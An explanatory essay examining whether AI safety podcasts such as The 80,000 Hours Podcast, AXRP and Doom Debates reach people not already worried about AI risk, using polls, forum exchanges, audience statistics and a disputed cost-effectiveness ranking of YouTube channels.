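# Whether AI safety podcasts reach beyond the already convinced

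## The shows, their audiences and what counts as already convinced

AI safety podcasts are shows, mostly long interviews, about the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe. Their makers usually take that risk seriously, and often have in mind an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Some makers want to convince people who aren't yet concerned, some want to help people already working on the problem, and many want to do both. People disagree about how far the shows reach beyond listeners who were already concerned.

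AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, is the most technical of the well-known shows. Daniel Filan, who launched it in December 2020, talks with researchers about their papers and how the work might reduce the risk of existential catastrophe. The 80,000 Hours Podcast covers ideas and careers. The non-profit behind it advises people on doing good with their careers and grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The Future of Life Institute Podcast belongs to an organisation that campaigns on the dangers of powerful AI. For Humanity and Doom Debates address the public directly. John Sherman, a journalist, makes For Humanity for people with no technical training. On Doom Debates, Liron Shapira argues about the danger from AI with his guests, some of whom dismiss it. The Cognitive Revolution, hosted by Nathan Labenz, is mainly for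 people who build with AI, and safety is one of its several subjects.

The Cognitive Revolution is a borderline case. AISafety.info, an introductory website about AI safety, keeps one list of podcasts with many episodes on the subject and another of podcasts with fewer, and The Cognitive Revolution is on the second. The first list includes The 80,000 Hours Podcast, but only for its AI episodes.

General-interest podcasts such as Making Sense or the Lex Fridman Podcast have broad audiences and cover AI risk only in some episodes. Someone who follows Fridman for the physicists and athletes may come across the subject by accident, while nearly all listeners to the AI X-risk Research Podcast have sought it out. This self-selection, the bias that arises when people choose whether to listen or to answer a survey, affects nearly all the evidence about who these shows reach.

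### Skeptics, AI ethics researchers and accelerationists

People outside the audience differ in which harms from AI worry them, as well as in how worried they are, so podcasts can't win them all over just by making them more worried. For example, in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) recount in *Views on AI aren't binary* that some of the criticism came from researchers who were themselves trying to reduce the harm AI does to society. These researchers objected that the letter put speculative dangers ahead of damage the industry was already causing.

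Those critics were AI ethics researchers, who study present harms of AI, such as bias, surveillance and labour conditions, and often object to the focus on extinction. They are worried about AI, many of them deeply. A skeptic doubts that AI will soon be powerful enough, or hard enough to control, to threaten humanity. A person can have either doubt without the other. An accelerationist believes that faster AI development is good and that slowing it does harm.

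Bristow and colleagues trace much of the quarrel between the ethics and safety camps to one factual disagreement. People in AI safety generally think that continued progress will eventually produce autonomous systems nobody can control, while their critics in AI ethics think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is close to zero. The camps also differ in their values, since safety researchers tend to consider the greatest number of people, including future generations, and ethics researchers tend to consider those who bear most of the burden now. Some ethics researchers add that talk of extinction serves AI companies because it makes their products sound powerful and distracts regulators from copyright, pay and privacy.

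Yet both camps distrust the companies and support many of the same regulations. Accelerationists have almost the reverse profile. They may agree with the host of a safety podcast that AI will soon transform the world but oppose every law the host wants. Bristow and colleagues cite the investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* as an example of a position that fits neither the ethics nor the safety stereotype. They also list other groups, including open-source developers, libertarians and security professionals.

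A survey that asked listeners only how worried they are about AI would count an ethics researcher as convinced, even though she may reject nearly everything argued on a safety podcast. Listeners also differ in what would persuade them, since evidence about what AI systems can do might move a skeptic but not an accelerationist, who already believes it.

### Hearing, agreeing, ranking and acting

Most people belong to none of these groups and have no worked-out position on AI. For them, it helps to divide being convinced into four steps: hearing the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, agreeing with it, giving the risk high priority among the world's problems, and acting on it, for instance by changing jobs, giving money or writing to a legislator. Someone is already convinced if they reached the third step before listening.

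American polls from 2025 and 2026 show that the public has largely taken the second step, at least loosely, but has mostly gone no further. Max Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that chose their respondents at random, leaving out online polls that anyone can join. All five found more Americans negative about AI than positive. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. That ratio of over five to one was up from about two to one in 2021.

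Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September survey, found that 38% of adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac also found that 86% favoured the kind of remedy that guests on these podcasts propose, which is to make AI developers meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. In an October poll by AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with the survey organisation NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Haley Bull, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

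On these numbers a podcast host might conclude that there is hardly anyone left to persuade. That would be a mistake, for two reasons.

The agreement is shallower than the 73% figure makes it look. The question's wording was "could potentially", so a person who puts the chance at one in a thousand can honestly say yes. When The Argument, a magazine that runs its own polls, asked 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026 whether AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, 27% said it was. People who are worried also don't necessarily have the podcasts' argument in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, though the second is the danger that AI safety researchers typically stress. In Pew's research from 2025, people who described the main risks in their own words most often named the erosion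 of human abilities and social connections. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed those findings on The 80,000 Hours Podcast and said a notable share of the answers mentioned two films, *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Rob Wiblin, the host, replied in effect that he partly shared the public's fears but would not put them first, and that he and almost everyone he talks to about AI are out of touch with how the public feels. So even the first step is uncertain, because many people have seen a film about a computer that kills people but have never heard why a researcher might expect a real system to slip out of control.

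The other reason is priority, which political scientists call salience. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to communicate AI risk to the public, defines salience as an issue's rank among the problems people think important, and links it to policy because officials respond to what voters rank high. AI ranks low, though how low depends on how pollsters ask the question.

- EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives the most generous figure. In an AP-NORC survey from October, 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote. Respondents could endorse many issues at once, and 85% endorsed the economy.
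- In a July poll of voters from the news outlet Puck (2026), respondents had to pick a first and a second issue from a list of sixteen. AI was one of the two for 4%, and the cost of living for 45%.
- With no list at all, in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, about 1% named the advancement of computers or technology in September 2026, the same share as in August.

The Argument's poll is the most useful of these surveys because it put both questions to the same people. Lakshya Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 6% of voters placed AI among their top two issues, and that 25% thought extinction likely but didn't place AI there. Since 27% thought extinction likely in total, roughly 2% of voters both thought so and ranked AI in their top two, fewer than one in ten of those who thought AI would probably end humanity. Most of the 6% who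 ranked AI high therefore did so for some other reason, perhaps jobs or data centres. The gap between believing and ranking is very large, but "don't care" is too harsh a summary of it, since voters limited to two choices may also care about other issues.

"Already convinced" therefore describes about three-quarters of American adults if it means expressing some concern to a pollster, or about one voter in fifty if it means believing extinction is likely and ranking the issue highly. A listener might tell a pollster she is very concerned about AI but name health care and the cost of living as her top issues. A podcast could still persuade her to rank AI higher, give her an argument for a concern that had rested on a half-remembered film, or lead her to do something about it. Researchers who asked her only whether AI concerned her, before and after she listened, would record no change.

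Public polls offer the least evidence on whether listeners act on what they hear. *Mapping the Podcast Ecosystem with the Structured Podcast Research Corpus* (Litterer, Jurgens and Card, 2024) cites Pew data from 2023 in which 36% of podcast listeners said a podcast had led them to change their lifestyle and 13% said one had led them to contribute to a political cause. These figures are self-reported and cover every sort of show, from true crime to diet advice.

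Party may be starting to matter too. When Wiblin interviewed Yam in September 2025, AI was a rare subject on which Americans mostly agreed across party lines. In Pew's 2026 figures, as Roser reports them, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. The gap was wider in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. YouGov's 24-point gap deserves less weight than Pew's seven-point gap because YouGov asked a different question and recruits from a panel that people volunteer to join, the kind of sample Roser excluded. If the gap is growing, the people a safety podcast has yet to reach will increasingly be conservatives.

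### What can be measured

No single piece of evidence settles whether the shows reach beyond the convinced, but there is evidence on who listens, who speaks, and what listening changes. A show could draw thousands of unconvinced listeners without changing any of their minds, or feature a critic every week for an audience that already agrees with the host. Litterer and colleagues point out that invitations reflect the preferences of hosts and their audiences, so guest lists provide some indirect information about listeners, but this information is weak and can't replace asking the listeners themselves.

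Audience size is the easiest thing to find and the easiest to misread, because the usual measures record different events.

A download is a request for an audio file. Most podcasts travel by RSS, a feed that lists new episodes and where apps can fetch them, and the company that hosts the audio logs each request. Many apps fetch new episodes automatically, so the log includes episodes that nobody played. It also doesn't show whether someone listened to all three hours of an episode or stopped during the introductions.

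A view means that someone started a video, and each platform decides how much they must watch for it to count. Since 2025, YouTube has counted every start for Shorts, its brief vertical clips. A million views of clips represent far less attention than a million views of a two-hour interview.

A subscriber is an account whose owner chose to follow the show. Subscribing is free and few people unsubscribe, so the total includes people who lost interest years ago. It also leaves out regular listeners who never subscribed.

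Engagement hours are the total time an audience spends listening or watching. They come closest to measuring attention, but they don't show how many people listened or how long each person spent. Ten thousand hours could come from 10,000 people who each heard one hour, or from 200 devoted listeners who each heard 50. A show that reached only people who were already convinced could easily produce the second pattern.

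Audience figures also depend on where listeners are counted. Litterer and colleagues, who assembled transcripts of 1.1 million episodes from May and June 2020, defined podcasts as audio distributed through RSS, which excludes video shows that exist only on YouTube. An analyst who relies on feeds will miss those shows, and one who adds feed downloads to YouTube views will count some people twice. None of the four measures records what listeners believed before the episode, so somebody has to ask them.

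## Three views of what AI safety podcasts achieve

People who make and follow AI safety podcasts hold roughly three views of what the shows achieve. Some think the shows mainly serve listeners who already share the hosts' concern. Others think they reach newcomers, mainly because YouTube recommends episodes to people who weren't looking for them. A third group thinks a show does more good by informing officials, researchers and people about to change careers than by persuading newcomers. The views overlap. In November 2025 Rob Wiblin, the host of The 80,000 Hours Podcast, drew on all three in one reply to a listener who had complained about the show.

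### The 80,000 Hours Podcast turns to AI

For most of its eight years, the 80,000 Hours podcast covered a wide range of topics, from the evaluation of aid programmes to America's changing role in the world. Early in 2025, 80,000 Hours advertised for a host and a chief of staff to help turn it into a media platform on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In November, Michelle Hutchinson wrote on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, that about 80% of episodes would be about AI for the foreseeable future (*Changes to the 80k podcast*, 2025).

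Hutchinson had recently taken charge of the show's strategy. Her main reason for the change was that a growing number of people in authority now have to make decisions about AI without any background in the technology, and the team had been learning about it for a decade. She hoped episodes would guide what listeners did in their current jobs and which jobs they took next.

The most popular reply came the next day from a reader named Matt Lerner and received 108 points, against 79 for the post. Lerner had begun to listen less, partly because he considers AI critically important and already thinks about it plenty at work. He also shared episodes with people outside effective altruism much less than before. He wrote that most of them were sick of hearing about AI and that the show no longer had anything else to draw them in.

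Several others had similar stories. A commenter called FJehn had recommended the podcast to dozens of people over the years, but to nobody since it turned to AI. Another commenter, "sn", who works in AI, found that fewer friends outside the movement would listen to the AI episodes. Christoph Hartmann complained about 80,000 Hours as a whole. He now recommended it to fewer people, and always warned them that it focused only on AI.

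These are a handful of volunteers on one forum, and fans of the old show had the most reason to write in. Still, their recommendations were one way outsiders found the podcast, so without them it could bring in fewer newcomers even if the fans kept listening. *Open positions to grow our podcast team*, an 80,000 Hours job advert from autumn 2025, put the year's listenership about 60% above the same period a year earlier. That growth more than made up for the lost recommendations, but the figure doesn't show whether the new listeners already cared about AI.

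### The case that the shows serve people who already agree

On 19 November, Wiblin joined the discussion and wrote that he too had started to worry that the show was narrow and repetitive. But he warned that it probably wouldn't be as interesting to the forum's readers as it once was, because the team now had a different idea of how the show would do good. Lerner answered that his main worry was that the show had become less interesting in general, not just to the forum's readers. He said it was now "a niche podcast for people who already think AI is very important". That description fits people who give AI high priority, who are far fewer than those merely concerned about it.

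Lerner argued that someone with no interest in AI won't start a three-hour interview about it, but might start one about vaccines, subscribe, and learn about AI later. If the team stops making vaccine episodes, it can't reach people that way. Lerner expected the largest gains to come from reaching new people, which economists call the extensive margin, rather than from further influencing existing listeners. He had in mind people who hold power but aren't AI specialists, and people whose views aren't yet well developed. Without them, he feared, the team was reaching only groups that were already convinced. He couldn't imagine anyone taking up work on AI because of the podcast, since such a person would never listen to it.

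Hutchinson had cited surveys from 2023 and 2024 in which people working on global risks credited the podcast with influencing their careers. The show still covered many subjects then, and that mixture may be what attracted people to the work, so the surveys fit Lerner's account as well as hers.

Another commenter thought episode length alone would keep newcomers away. Even willing listeners had trouble finding two to four hours for a complex subject, the commenter argued, and someone who wasn't yet motivated was unlikely to try. Hutchinson replied that the team was interested in experimenting with length and had begun putting more work into short written summaries.

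Makers of other shows have described similar audiences. In *Why I Started Doom Debates & How to Succeed in AI Risk Communications*, Liron Shapira (2026) told a group of video creators that his audience was 96% male and that the technical detail made his show "a little bit niche". He started it after years of listening angrily to podcasts on which prominent guests dismissed the danger and the host agreed. He said his keenest viewers feel the same frustration and are relieved that someone is answering back, so these viewers were already convinced before they watched.

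Such viewers also fund the show. According to Shapira's *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?*, they had given Doom Debates more than $200,000 by the middle of 2026, $185,000 of it from three people, while YouTube advertising brought in about $5,000 a year. Donations on that scale reveal little about the thousands who watch without donating, but they give a host reason to keep a few committed supporters happy.

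Michaël Trazzi, who makes the podcast The Inside View, says in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025) that people who watch AI safety content on YouTube tend to subscribe to all the channels. He calls this an intuition from talking to viewers. If he is right, adding up the audiences of several shows mostly counts the same people several times.

### The case that YouTube brings newcomers

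Wiblin replied to Lerner that people on audio apps and people on YouTube behave very differently, and in some ways in opposite ways. An interview that goes over familiar points about AGI would be tedious for Lerner and add little for regular subscribers. But if it makes those points very well, YouTube may recommend it to people who have never heard them, and it may persuade some of those people.

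Hutchinson had described part of the same pattern a week earlier. Most of the show's growth over the past year had come on YouTube, where, as far as the team could tell, viewers rarely find a new episode through a subscription. Followers make up much of the audience on a podcast app, so a newcomer usually has to hear about the show from somebody first. YouTube might recommend an interview about AI to someone who has been watching videos about the job market and has never heard of the host, the organisation or effective altruism.

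If Wiblin is right, the forum complaints are poor evidence about newcomers. The people complaining had heard the arguments many times and were driven away by the repetition, which isn't a problem for someone hearing an argument for the first time. Lerner thanked him and called the point about YouTube particularly informative.

But Wiblin wrote only that such an interview could persuade people, and gave no example of one that had. Hutchinson was also tentative, saying that the audiences the team could reach on YouTube might be much worse than those it reached by other means, in which case it might make fewer and better episodes. Many viewers who come to a video through recommendations also leave quickly. Shapira told the creators that half or more of the people who start a video drop off within the first minute, and that he and his producer spend a couple of hours on that minute.

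Viewers can also be new to a show without being new to the idea of AI risk. Mikey Posada, one of the creators in Shapira's audience, had discovered Doom Debates the previous Saturday through a debate with Mike Israetel, a sports scientist with a large following. Posada was the kind of viewer a host hopes to gain from a well-known guest, but he was already concerned about AI and put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10 to 20%.

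Other makers say they want to reach the general public. The AI Risk Network describes its podcast *For Humanity* as the AI risk podcast "for regular people", and the show deals only with human extinction. When its host, John Sherman, joined the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, in May 2025, he said he wanted to make the danger part of everyday conversation at home. The center's *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement* announced a network of new podcasts that would use humour and parental instinct to reach people "far beyond the academic and policy worlds".

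Shapira's mission is to raise both awareness of existential risk and the standard of debate about it. He calls his show the top of the funnel, where people discover the subject before looking for a next step. In his appeal for donations, he expects mainstream interest to rise quickly and thinks the show could grow 10 to 100 times larger within one to three years. These statements show that the makers want newcomers, but not whether they attract many.

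### The case that persuading newcomers is not the main job

Wiblin also questioned whether his show needed to win over strangers. He wrote that the best strategy might well make it less interesting to most people. His example was the AI Policy Podcast from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He finds it much less interesting than his own show used to be, but very influential. He thinks the choice of strategy depends on whether a podcast works mainly by persuading people or by giving them something useful once other things have persuaded them. A show might also help people who work on AI understand difficult issues better.

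This view rests on the idea that listeners differ enormously in what they can do. One official drafting a rule on AI may do more with a good interview than ten thousand commuters who agree with every word. 80,000 Hours said in its autumn advert that it wanted to shape the thinking of "the people building and governing transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to remake society. It looked for staff who could get episodes to the right decision-makers at the right moment and help listeners find influential jobs or use the ones they had.

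The team also believes that the important decisions will fall within the next few years. If so, a listener who could act this year matters more than one who could act in ten years. Hutchinson gave that as the reason for paying less attention to university students, even though they are flexible about what they work on and often keen to hear about different world views. A team whose main aim was to change minds would probably have paid students more attention.

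AXRP, the technical show, suits this view best. Its host, Filan, doesn't mention winning over the public when he describes it. On a page asking for support, AXRP tells listeners that there are few enough of them for one person's feedback to be really informative. For Humanity would be failing if its audience were that small, but a small audience may include most of the potential listeners for a show that helps researchers follow one another's work.

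Trazzi sorts the effects of an AI safety video in much the same way, using a scheme from Austin Chen, who had helped rank such videos by cost-effectiveness. A video can introduce people to the subject, convince them to act, or inform people who already work in the field. Trazzi thinks that podcasts, especially technical ones, mostly inform people in the field, though some also lead listeners to act. He leaves introductions to short clips.

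Trazzi also argues that minutes watched is the wrong measure if the aim is action. A small YouTube channel called Siliconversations made a video urging viewers to email their representatives about AI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A video by the larger channel Rational Animations, made with the same campaign group, ControlAI, drew about 1.4 million views but, Trazzi believes, far fewer emails. He attributes the difference to how relentlessly the smaller channel asked. The comparison supports the claim that a video with more views can have less influence, but not the claim that a specialist audience is more willing to act.

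There is little direct evidence that the right people are listening. 80,000 Hours says that it regularly hears from people in government and at leading AI companies who find the episodes useful, and De Santis (2026) repeated this in an August post advertising jobs. But listeners who got nothing from an episode rarely write to say so, and the organisation does not say how many people it has heard from. One of the advertised jobs involved taking on projects that were falling "between the cracks", such as evaluating the impact of episodes.

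Lerner and Wiblin disagreed less on this than their exchange first suggests. Lerner thought it was great to aim at powerful decision-makers. He pointed out that many of them aren't AI specialists, and that an official who suddenly has to decide something about AI may never have thought about extinction. A show that informed such an official would therefore also be reaching a newcomer. But Lerner doubted that the official would choose to listen to a show that was nearly always about AI.

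### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about where newcomers come from. Lerner expected them to arrive through a friend's recommendation or an episode on another subject, while Wiblin expected them to come through YouTube. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI's own videos drew about 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, so perhaps most newcomers discover the subject on other creators' channels. One commenter on the forum similarly argued that a show with a hundred times the audience could spend only a tenth of its time on AI and still expose far more people to the ideas. To choose between these accounts, someone would have to ask people who are now concerned about AI where they first encountered the idea.

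People who hold the three views also want different guests. Wiblin ended his reply to Lerner by agreeing that the show had moved too far from what people liked about it, and that he needed more unexpected guests and points of view and a wider range of topics. Yarrow Bouchard, another commenter, had asked for well-known researchers who doubt that today's methods will lead to AGI. Bouchard argued that hosts who talk only to people who agree with them lose track of what others find unconvincing and so never learn to answer it. A commenter called HillaryfromCanada wanted guests from more countries, faiths and walks of life, because discussion of AI risk came mostly from white men with technical interests. Shapira invites his opponents but says only about one in ten accepts. For a show meant to inform officials, a guest who can explain a draft law clearly may be more useful than a critic.

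The 80,000 Hours Podcast has changed since then. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who joined as a host, told the forum that the show had fully embraced video and was trying new formats, and she asked for guest ideas. By August 2026 it had four hosts. But it hasn't gone back to its old range, and 80,000 Hours now bills it as "the most important conversations about artificial intelligence".

The makers' accounts are least helpful for judging whether listening changes anyone's mind. Shapira thinks persuasion has become harder. When ChatGPT was new, he could unsettle people with a single post about an expert's fears, but now many have decided that there is no danger and the same post has no effect. Trazzi thinks people need to meet the arguments repeatedly. He came across *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very quickly, first in a podcast interview, then in the full text, then in two videos and in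 clips he edited himself, and he understood it better each time. But he had been making videos about AI safety since long before the scenario came out, so the repetition helped him understand a subject he already cared about. He also says an interview with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who expects catastrophe, led many people to join the campaign group PauseAI, but he gives no number and doesn't say what they believed before they watched it.

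## How many people listen, and what the counts leave out

The 80,000 Hours Podcast has the fullest public audience record of any AI safety podcast. 80,000 Hours gave five years of figures for the show in its review of 2023 to mid-2025. The last column here is the show's hours divided by its number of interviews.

| Year | Interviews | Engagement hours | Subscribers | Hours per interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
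| 2020 | 24 | 128,881 | 32,369 | 5,370 |
| 2021 | 29 | 195,902 | 41,190 | 6,755 |
| 2022 | 33 | 275,194 | 60,738 | 8,339 |
| 2023 | 31 | 306,205 | 78,445 | 9,878 |
| 2024 | 45 | 374,880 | 99,416 | 8,331 |

Subscribers and hours both roughly tripled between 2020 and 2024. The organisation calls the figures its best guess, and some differ from those in its earlier reviews because it has changed how it tracks them. The hours include feeds besides the main one, so the last column is approximate.

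In 2024 the team released 45% more interviews than in 2023, but total listening hours rose by only 22%, so listening time per interview fell by about 16%. If enough existing fans played every episode, the extra interviews could have raised the total without any new listeners.

Nearly all of the growth in 2024 came from video, which the team began to prioritise late that year. YouTube supplied 20% of the year's engagement time, or about 75,000 hours. That leaves about 300,000 hours on Spotify, Apple Podcasts and other audio platforms, close to the show's total for 2023. In March 2025, engagement time was 43% above the previous monthly record, and in June it was 59% above March. YouTube's share had reached 64% by June. These figures imply that people spent at least seven times as long on the show's YouTube videos that June as in an average month of 2024. Audio listening changed far less. Halfway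 through 2025, the organisation estimated that the show was on course for 560,000 hours that year, about 50% more than in 2024.

80,000 Hours thought its YouTube growth might be less exciting than growth elsewhere, because viewers there may be less engaged than the rest of its audience. That is a reasonable worry for a team that wants to influence careers, but we would also expect newcomers to be less engaged. Someone who watches 20 minutes of an interview on a show they had never heard of is less engaged than a subscriber of six years, but much more likely to be hearing the argument for the first time. Engagement figures can't distinguish a newcomer who found the argument interesting from a bored viewer who already agreed with it.

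Subscriptions grew more slowly than listening hours. Hutchinson put total subscriptions across Spotify, YouTube and Apple Podcasts at about 127,000 in November 2025, 28% more than in 2024. Even if subscribers had done all the listening in 2024, they would have averaged 3.8 hours each that year, less than two episodes, so many of them must hardly listen.

The organisation's job adverts describe the audience more loosely. In autumn 2025, 80,000 Hours advertised that episodes reached "tens or hundreds of thousands of people". By August 2026, De Santis put it at "tens of thousands". Neither advert explains what counts as reaching someone, so the change may reflect more careful writing rather than a smaller audience. Meanwhile, 80,000 Hours said in its *Half-year update* for late 2025 that new hires would take the podcast staff from seven to ten.

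### From hours to people

The 374,880 hours of engagement in 2024 are equivalent to about 3,600 people hearing every minute of every new interview. Play Podcasts, a podcast directory, gives the show's median episode length as 2 hours 20 minutes. At that length, the year's 45 interviews total about 105 hours, and dividing the hours of engagement by 105 gives the number of listeners. In its review, 80,000 Hours compares the same total to around 43 people listening day and night all year.

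The real audience was larger than 3,600, because few people finish everything. If the average listener heard a third of each interview, the same hours would represent about 10,700 people. If 40,000 people listened at some point in the year, they averaged a little over nine hours each, or about four full episodes. The total hours are therefore consistent with the claim that interviews reach tens of thousands of people.

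Listening to old episodes, by contrast, would lower the estimate. The directory listed 338 episodes by mid-2026, about 760 hours, and a new listener may well start with an interview from 2019. If half of the listening in 2024 went to episodes from earlier years, the new interviews had the equivalent of only 1,800 complete listeners. The median also covers the show's whole history, not just 2024, though this matters less.

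The difference matters for persuasion, because forty thousand people who each hear four episodes could include many who are still undecided, while a few thousand who hear everything have probably made up their minds already.

Moving to YouTube probably increased the number of people who watch or listen to 80,000 Hours more than the total hours they spend on it. Trazzi, who makes The Inside View, found that viewers watched an average of 12% of his most popular podcast episodes on YouTube. For a median 80,000 Hours interview, 12% is 17 minutes, so each hour of watching would represent between three and four views. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for 80,000 Hours, and one person can account for several views. Still, if its viewers behave at all like Trazzi's, the show reached many more people in 2025 than in 2024, though most of them watched only briefly.

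### AXRP and the other shows

AXRP's download figures appear in a question on the forecasting site Manifold, *Will any AXRP episode released in 2024 get >10,000 downloads*. The average episode got 416 downloads in its first 30 days in 2021, 780 in 2022 and 1,768 in 2023, when the most popular episode got 3,524. The counts follow an advertising industry standard meant to filter out spam. They exclude YouTube and downloads made after the first 30 days.

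AXRP's audience roughly doubled each year but was still very small by the standards of general-interest podcasts. Even if half of the downloads in 2023 had gone to people new to the subject, that would have been fewer than 900 per episode, which limits how many outsiders AXRP can have brought in directly.

Much of the public information about the audiences of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, For Humanity and Doom Debates comes from one attempt to rank AI safety channels on YouTube by value for money. Its figures for podcasts turned out to be unreliable, and its method involves a judgement about whose attention is worth having.

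### Putting a value on a minute of watching

Marcus Abramovitch recommends grants for Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, including several AI safety video makers. In September 2025, Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, presented a method he had worked on with Austin Chen. He wanted donors to be able to compare AI safety projects as they already compare health charities. His unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute (QAVM), a minute of watching multiplied by three weights:

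QAVM = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

- Qa is the quality of the audience. A person chosen at random from the whole world counts as 1, and someone with more influence, money or talent counts as more. Abramovitch expected most channels to fall between 1 and 10, but thought an audience consisting only of the American president might deserve a billion.
- Qf is the fidelity of the message, meaning how well viewers take in something important. The standard is an average video by Robert Miles, a British explainer of AI safety. If an evaluator would exchange two minutes of another video for one minute of Miles, that video gets 0.5.
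- Qm is the alignment of the message with the evaluator's own aims, from 1 for the message the evaluator most wants to spread to −1 for its exact opposite.

Abramovitch then divided the result by the cost in dollars. He counted unpaid work at its market rate, since people who start out unpaid usually want a salary later, and he subtracted advertising and sponsorship income.

Suppose a two-hour interview gets 10,000 views, and viewers watch 12% of it on average. That makes 144,000 viewer minutes. With an audience weight of 6, a fidelity of 0.5 and full agreement with the message, the total is 432,000 QAVMs. If the interview cost $2,000, that is 216 QAVMs per dollar, within the range of 150 to 300 that Abramovitch found for good channels. For comparison, he calculated that paying people the world's average wage to watch videos would yield 10 viewer minutes per dollar, and that a Super Bowl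 advert would yield about 24 QAVMs per dollar.

In his results, channels that earn money and well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes gave the best value. Long podcasts and very short clips did worse. In the comments, he called the advantage of medium-length videos a very weak claim because he had too few channels to be sure.

The Cognitive Revolution was an exception, and came near the top even though it is a podcast of long interviews. Much of its advantage came from its revenue. Abramovitch estimated that over two years it cost $750,000 and earned $500,000, so he divided its viewing by the net cost of $250,000, which tripled its score. The revenue suggests that sponsors value Labenz's listeners, but it doesn't show how many of them were worried about AI before they started listening.

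The ranking also left out audio listening. Labenz told Abramovitch that The Cognitive Revolution gets more engagement from audio, and in 2024 audio platforms accounted for four-fifths of the time people spent with The 80,000 Hours Podcast. Counting a podcast's full cost but only its YouTube audience makes it look worse than it is. Abramovitch planned to extend the work to audio but found the data hard to get.

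### Trazzi's corrections

Several of the people Abramovitch had ranked disputed his numbers. Trazzi made the most detailed objections in a comment on *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* on 13 September 2025. Abramovitch had given Trazzi's channels very low scores, so Trazzi had a stake in the outcome, but anyone could check his main correction against YouTube's public view counts.

Abramovitch credited the Future of Life Institute Podcast with 17 million views. Trazzi pointed out that this was the total for the institute's entire channel, including about 12 million views for three videos about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. He counted about 1 million for the podcast episodes alone. Abramovitch also assumed that viewers watch 33% of a video when its creator hadn't sent in their own data. Trazzi thought that was plausible for a 12-minute explainer but far too high for a podcast,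 and cited 12% for his own most-viewed episodes.

Replacing 17 million views with 1 million divides the podcast's estimate by 17, and replacing 33% with 12% divides it by a further 2.75. Together, the two corrections divide it by about 47.

The actual cut was probably smaller. The factor of 47 is right only if the videos Trazzi took out were as long, on average, as the interviews he left in. But Abramovitch's script multiplied each video's views by its length, and the films about weapons were probably much shorter than a podcast episode. If the interviews ran for 90 minutes and everything else for 10, the two corrections together would reduce the viewer minutes about eightfold. The 12% is also uncertain, because it comes from Trazzi's show, not the institute's. Even an eightfold error could move a show from one end of a ranking to the other.

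Abramovitch replied two days later. He agreed that he had calculated the numbers for the whole channel, said they had a wide margin of error, and hoped to update them once the institute answered him. He denied making data errors. By the summer of 2026 he still had not corrected the text of his post, although he had added at least one other entry to the spreadsheet behind it.

The mistake carried over into Michael Dickens's ranking of the same channels by views per dollar, which he posted in a comment on the EA Forum. The Future of Life Institute Podcast got 35, The Cognitive Revolution 23, the AI Risk Network (which makes For Humanity) 8 and Doom Debates 1. With 1 million views and the same $500,000 cost, the institute's podcast would get 2 and fall from near the top of the list to just above the bottom.

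Other errors made channels look worse than they were. Abramovitch estimated that people had watched Robert Miles's channel for 31.6 million minutes, but Miles looked up the figure and found 46.4 million. The estimate also left out his popular guest videos for the channel Computerphile, and he thought he had received much less than the $1 million Abramovitch assumed. He calculated that the ranking understated his value for money by a factor of at least 12. Trazzi said that the estimated viewing time for his TikTok clips was too low by a factor of ten. The published ranking is therefore best treated as a demonstration of a method, and a channel's position can be trusted only where its owner supplied the data.

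The underlying view counts aren't entirely reliable either. In *Digging deeper into YouTube's view count discrepancy* (2025), the video maker Jeff Geerling reported that his counted views fell substantially while his income and his viewers' engagement held steady. He suspected that ad blockers had begun to block the signal YouTube uses to count a view. If so, channels with technical audiences, including most AI safety podcasts, would lose the most counted views, because their viewers are more likely to use ad blockers.

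Shapira, the host of Doom Debates, objected instead that comparing a young show's first-year costs with its first-year audience penalises shows that need investment before they grow. He argued that the same method would have ranked Lex Fridman's podcast low when it was new. Dickens agreed that most of Doom Debates' expected value comes from the chance that it becomes very popular. Abramovitch refused to count future growth, because every creator expects to grow and he had no fair way to choose among their forecasts. Shapira's point is a good one for donors, but possible growth doesn't show whom Doom Debates reaches now.

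### Whether the hundredth minute counts as much as the first

Multiplying by minutes also favours long shows, because it treats one person who watches for 100 minutes as equal to 100 people who each watch for one. Dickens thought the hundredth minute probably matters far less than the first. Abramovitch answered that hardly anyone acts on a one-minute video, but people sometimes act after a long podcast or a book.

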